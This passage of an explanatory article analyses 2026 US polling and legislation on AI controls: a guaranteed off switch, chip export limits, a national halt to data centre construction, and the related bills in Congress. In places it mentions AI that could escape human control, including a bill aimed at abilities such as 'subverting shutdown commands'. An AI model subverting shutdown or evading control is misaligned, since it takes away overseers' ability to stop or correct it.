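| A guaranteed off switch | Agrees, because she thinks there is one already | Agrees, because he thinks nothing guarantees one |
| An official who can order a shutdown | Opposes it as needless bureaucracy | Supports it |
| A national halt to building data centres | Supports it, because her electricity bill has gone up | Opposes it, because he wants data centres built where American inspectors can reach them |

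A pollster would find no difference between them by asking only about the off switch, but might conclude from asking only about the halt that Anna was the one who feared AI.

### The off switch

In its June 2026 poll of likely voters, the AI Policy Institute found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems and 6% did not. Support was 88% among Democrats, 86% among independents and 83% among Republicans. It was lower among voters under 35, at 74%.

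Voters were asked to agree or disagree with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." The statement did not mention who would hold the switch, how it would work or what it would cost. The institute describes three kinds of control that could count as an off switch. Governments could restrict access to specialised chips, companies could withdraw or limit a model already in use, and somebody could cut a data centre's power or network connection. A voter who imagined a company withdrawing its model could have answered without thinking about electricity.

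The format also encouraged agreement. In the questionnaire published by the AI Policy Institute, the off switch comes after two other statements about control, the first of which is that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI. If voters saw the statements in that order, most had already agreed twice before they reached the off switch. It is also hard to object to a safety device with no apparent drawbacks.

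Even sincere agreement would not reveal what a voter believes about dependence, because the word "guaranteed" can appeal both to someone who assumes that AI can always be switched off and to someone who fears that one day it can't.

No other poll is a close match, but several included questions about stopping or restricting powerful AI. The most relevant is a September survey by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress, reported by the progressive news site Common Dreams. The firm asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities.

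| Measure | What pollsters offered | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | Agree or disagree | 86% | 6% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies show they can control it | Agree or disagree | 82% | 8% |
| Required safety tests before release | Support or oppose, after arguments on both sides | 71% | 13% |
| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence (Data for Progress) | Support or oppose | 68% | 25% |
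| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | The ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same temporary ban | The ban or safety rules | 21% | 66% |

All the rows except the fourth come from the AI Policy Institute. In its poll, voters read arguments for and against eight proposals, and support for those ranged from 55% to 71%. The proposals differ, so the format cannot explain the whole gap between their support and the 86% for the off switch. But 86% is probably close to the most support an off switch could get under any wording, and support would probably be lower if the question mentioned costs or possible misuse.

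The last two rows suggest that many people will back a ban if the alternative is no rules, but not if a milder option is available. Some of the 68% who supported the bill in the Data for Progress poll might also drop their support if offered a milder option. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would create a federal agency to oversee, among other things, the removal of dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". So the bill is a better fit for people who fear that an off switch would fail than for people who think AI's need for electricity already keeps it under control.

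### Support without fear of catastrophe

Many people who want an off switch for AI are not mainly worried about it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% of voters wanted the switch and 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, so at least 30% wanted the switch without being mainly concerned. Among voters under 35, the figures were 74% and 41%, so at least 33% did. Voters who were not mainly concerned may still have had some worries, because they include people who called themselves neutral.

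The focus groups that backed controls whether or not they feared catastrophe support the same conclusion. Conservatives in those groups were more receptive to particular measures than to "more regulation" in general, according to Engagious. Some liberals had doubts about people, as Ben did, and questioned whether companies would obey the rules or the government would enforce them competently.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which campaign messages would move Americans to act on AI, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

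Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times. A theme scored zero if people picked its messages as most and least compelling equally often. Because people had to choose, they could not rate every message as important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about harms that people can relate to their own lives.

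The result is evidence against the idea that people must fear extinction before they will act, but it does not show that they will act without any worry. Losing a job to AI and a child's attachment to a chatbot are worries too. The scores are also relative, so although jobs came first and existential risk last among the 18 messages, they do not show how strongly any message moved people.

The researchers also did not measure support for any policy. Voters who want an off switch may still not sign a petition for one. In related focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw their own job security as a political matter, which casts some doubt on how much the winning messages would achieve.

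Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single message about an AI therapist pulled the mental-health average down from about zero. Most of the researchers work for organisations that want the public more engaged with AI's risks, and they argue at length that warnings of extinction backfire. The test took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, which made such warnings more believable to the Engagious groups.

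None of the six themes was about electricity, data centres or the workers behind AI. So the test cannot show whether the message "AI needs our power grid" would lead people to demand controls or reassure them that controls are unnecessary.

Other polling is consistent with the finding about jobs. When a pollster asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or about it escaping human control, they leaned towards economic disruption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

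### Chips and computing power

Chip controls rely on AI's dependence on hardware, because a developer who cannot get enough chips cannot train the largest models. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 64% of voters supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, while 16% opposed them. Support was higher among Republicans (72%) than Democrats (61%).

This support seems to be mostly about foreign rivals. The survey's argument for limits was that they would stop adversaries from using American technology against the United States. In a separate question, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and 17% to giving developers freedom to innovate. A voter who wants to keep AI from enemies might still want American companies to have as many chips as possible. The question about limits also combined software with hardware, so it doesn't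 show how many people see chips in particular as essential to AI.

The institute did not ask whether the government should limit the chips or computing power that a company may use in the United States. That question would better test the second conclusion, because such a limit would also restrain American developers. Support for keeping chips from China is a poor predictor of support for a domestic limit.

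In the Engagious groups, conservatives were more concerned than liberals about China getting hold of chips, and some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so their objection was to the United States acting alone.

### A national halt to construction

Halting data centre construction would restrict AI because AI needs space and electricity, but people can support a halt without caring about AI. In May 2026, Heatmap found that majorities in both parties supported a nationwide halt.

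| Registered voters | Support a national halt | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 66% | 19% |
| Independents | 58% | 21% |
| Republicans | 55% | 28% |

Rural voters were almost ten points more likely than others to support a moratorium. More than half of all respondents held data centres largely responsible for rising electricity prices, and nearly half were pessimistic about AI's effect on their lives. Heatmap presents both views as causes of opposition, but its figures don't show how many people held both. Since support was at least 55% in every party group and pessimism was below 50%, at least one person in twenty, and possibly far more, supported a moratorium without being pessimistic about AI.

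In a later ABC News poll, reported in American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), 66% opposed building more data centres in the United States and 72% opposed them in their own communities. People can oppose more construction without wanting the law to forbid it, so the 66% may include some who would reject a moratorium.

The think tank Third Way asked people about data centres built "the right way", which would use no water and pass no electricity costs on to households. Even so, 41% opposed building them in their state and 43% were in favour (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026, *What's in It for Me?*). If respondents believed this promise, the remaining opposition was about something other than bills and water.

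People who still object may not be objecting to AI. A data centre would still bring noise, traffic and pollution, and some respondents probably didn't believe the promise of cheap electricity. The AI Policy Institute addressed a different objection by asking about a local data centre that came with rules on AI, and 38% still preferred a ban. The two questions differ too much to compare directly, but neither promise alone came close to ending the opposition. A pollster could learn more by offering some respondents cheap electricity, some AI rules, some both and some neither.

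Sagatelova and Becker conclude from an online discussion with 100 swing voters that opposition has less to do with AI than with distrust of companies and government. Participants did complain about tax breaks and broken promises. But after watching the broadcaster Tucker Carlson ask whether 2,000 permanent jobs at a data centre in Utah would justify AI's effect on other American workers, they overwhelmingly sided with him, and his objection was at least partly to AI.

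### The bills in Congress and their sponsors' reasons

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the main moratorium bill in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed with a House version in June. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws setting certain conditions. Under those laws, federal officials would have to approve AI products before release, and workers would have to share in the economic gains. New data centres could not raise household bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to get local consent and create union jobs.

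The moratorium would slow AI's growth, but existing data centres could keep running. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says the aim is to "slow down the development of AI to give democracy a chance to catch up". The bill applies the second conclusion, because a halt to construction can slow AI only if AI needs new buildings. Developers might still make progress with better software or by building abroad. The bill partly addresses building abroad by banning exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without similar laws. Those countries could include allies, so the ban goes well beyond the limits on adversaries that voters supported.

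Opponents give a different reason for thinking it would fail. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, replied that "A moratorium is China First", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026). He could accept that AI depends on data centres and still oppose the bill, because that dependence means a country that stopped building them might fall behind.

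Sanders bases his case mainly on AI itself. The bill's findings cite ten warnings, six of them about jobs. The others concern the speed of change, surveillance, human extinction and the electricity that one data centre in Louisiana will use. The findings also list six calls to regulate or pause AI. None of the 16 entries mentions water. The conditions for lifting the moratorium are more local, and most concern how companies build and run data centres.

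The emphasis had shifted slightly by June. Sanders's office had listed "the future of humanity" among the things that harmful AI products threaten. The corresponding passage of *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, has "long-term economic and social stability" instead. Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of "existential harm" in the same release, so the tone may have changed more than the belief.

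Other members of Congress want to restrict data centres for reasons that have little to do with dangerous AI. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes a bill on electricity costs that Hawley, a Republican senator, sponsored before he called for a moratorium in November.

| Bill | What it would do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez) | Stop construction until Congress passes new laws | AI's dangers and job losses, along with bills and the environment |
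| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | AI that people cannot control |
| GRID Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Make data centres have their own power source | Household bills |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Make state regulators consider charging data centres for their electricity costs | Household bills |
| Protecting Our Public Lands from Data Centers Act (Dexter) | Keep data centres off public land | Hunting, fishing, hiking and grazing |

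The bill on charging for electricity went furthest, passing the House overwhelmingly, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Critics objected that it would require regulators only to consider the charges, not to impose them. Senate Democrats later blocked the bill, according to Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece by campaigners who cite electricity bills, water and AI safety together in arguing for a moratorium.

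In March, the Associated Press reported that the Sanders bill was unlikely to advance (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026). Its prospects have since improved, because Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and some of their House leaders called for a national moratorium in November. *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) attributes the wider backlash to concerns about the environment and energy costs. Supporters with different motives may disagree about when to lift a moratorium. If data centres paid for all their own electricity, that might satisfy people worried about their bills, but it would not address worries about uncontrollable AI.

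### Belief and policy in the same people

None of these pollsters appears to have asked the same people both what AI depends on and which controls they support, so any link between the two is inferred.

The closest evidence comes from Field's survey of specialists, in which those who wanted superhuman AI soon were more likely to believe that people can always turn AI off. That fits the first conclusion, in which confidence makes restrictions seem unnecessary. But believing that people can turn AI off is different from believing that AI needs people or electricity, and some specialists may have come to believe it because they wanted the technology.

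A new poll would need to ask about a more divisive policy than the off switch, which 86% of voters agreed with. If half of voters believed AI depends on people and half did not, agreement in the two halves could differ by at most 28 points (100% and 72%), and a realistic difference would be much smaller. A question about limiting computing power at home would probably divide voters more.

Pollsters would also have to ask whether people expect companies to shut down a dangerous system without being forced to, because Anna and Ben disagree about that. If belief in dependence mainly reassures people, those who hold it should be less supportive of every kind of control. If it mainly persuades them that controls can work, they should be more supportive of limits on chips and electricity, but no more supportive than anyone else of measures such as safety tests, which don't rely on cutting off anything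 AI needs.
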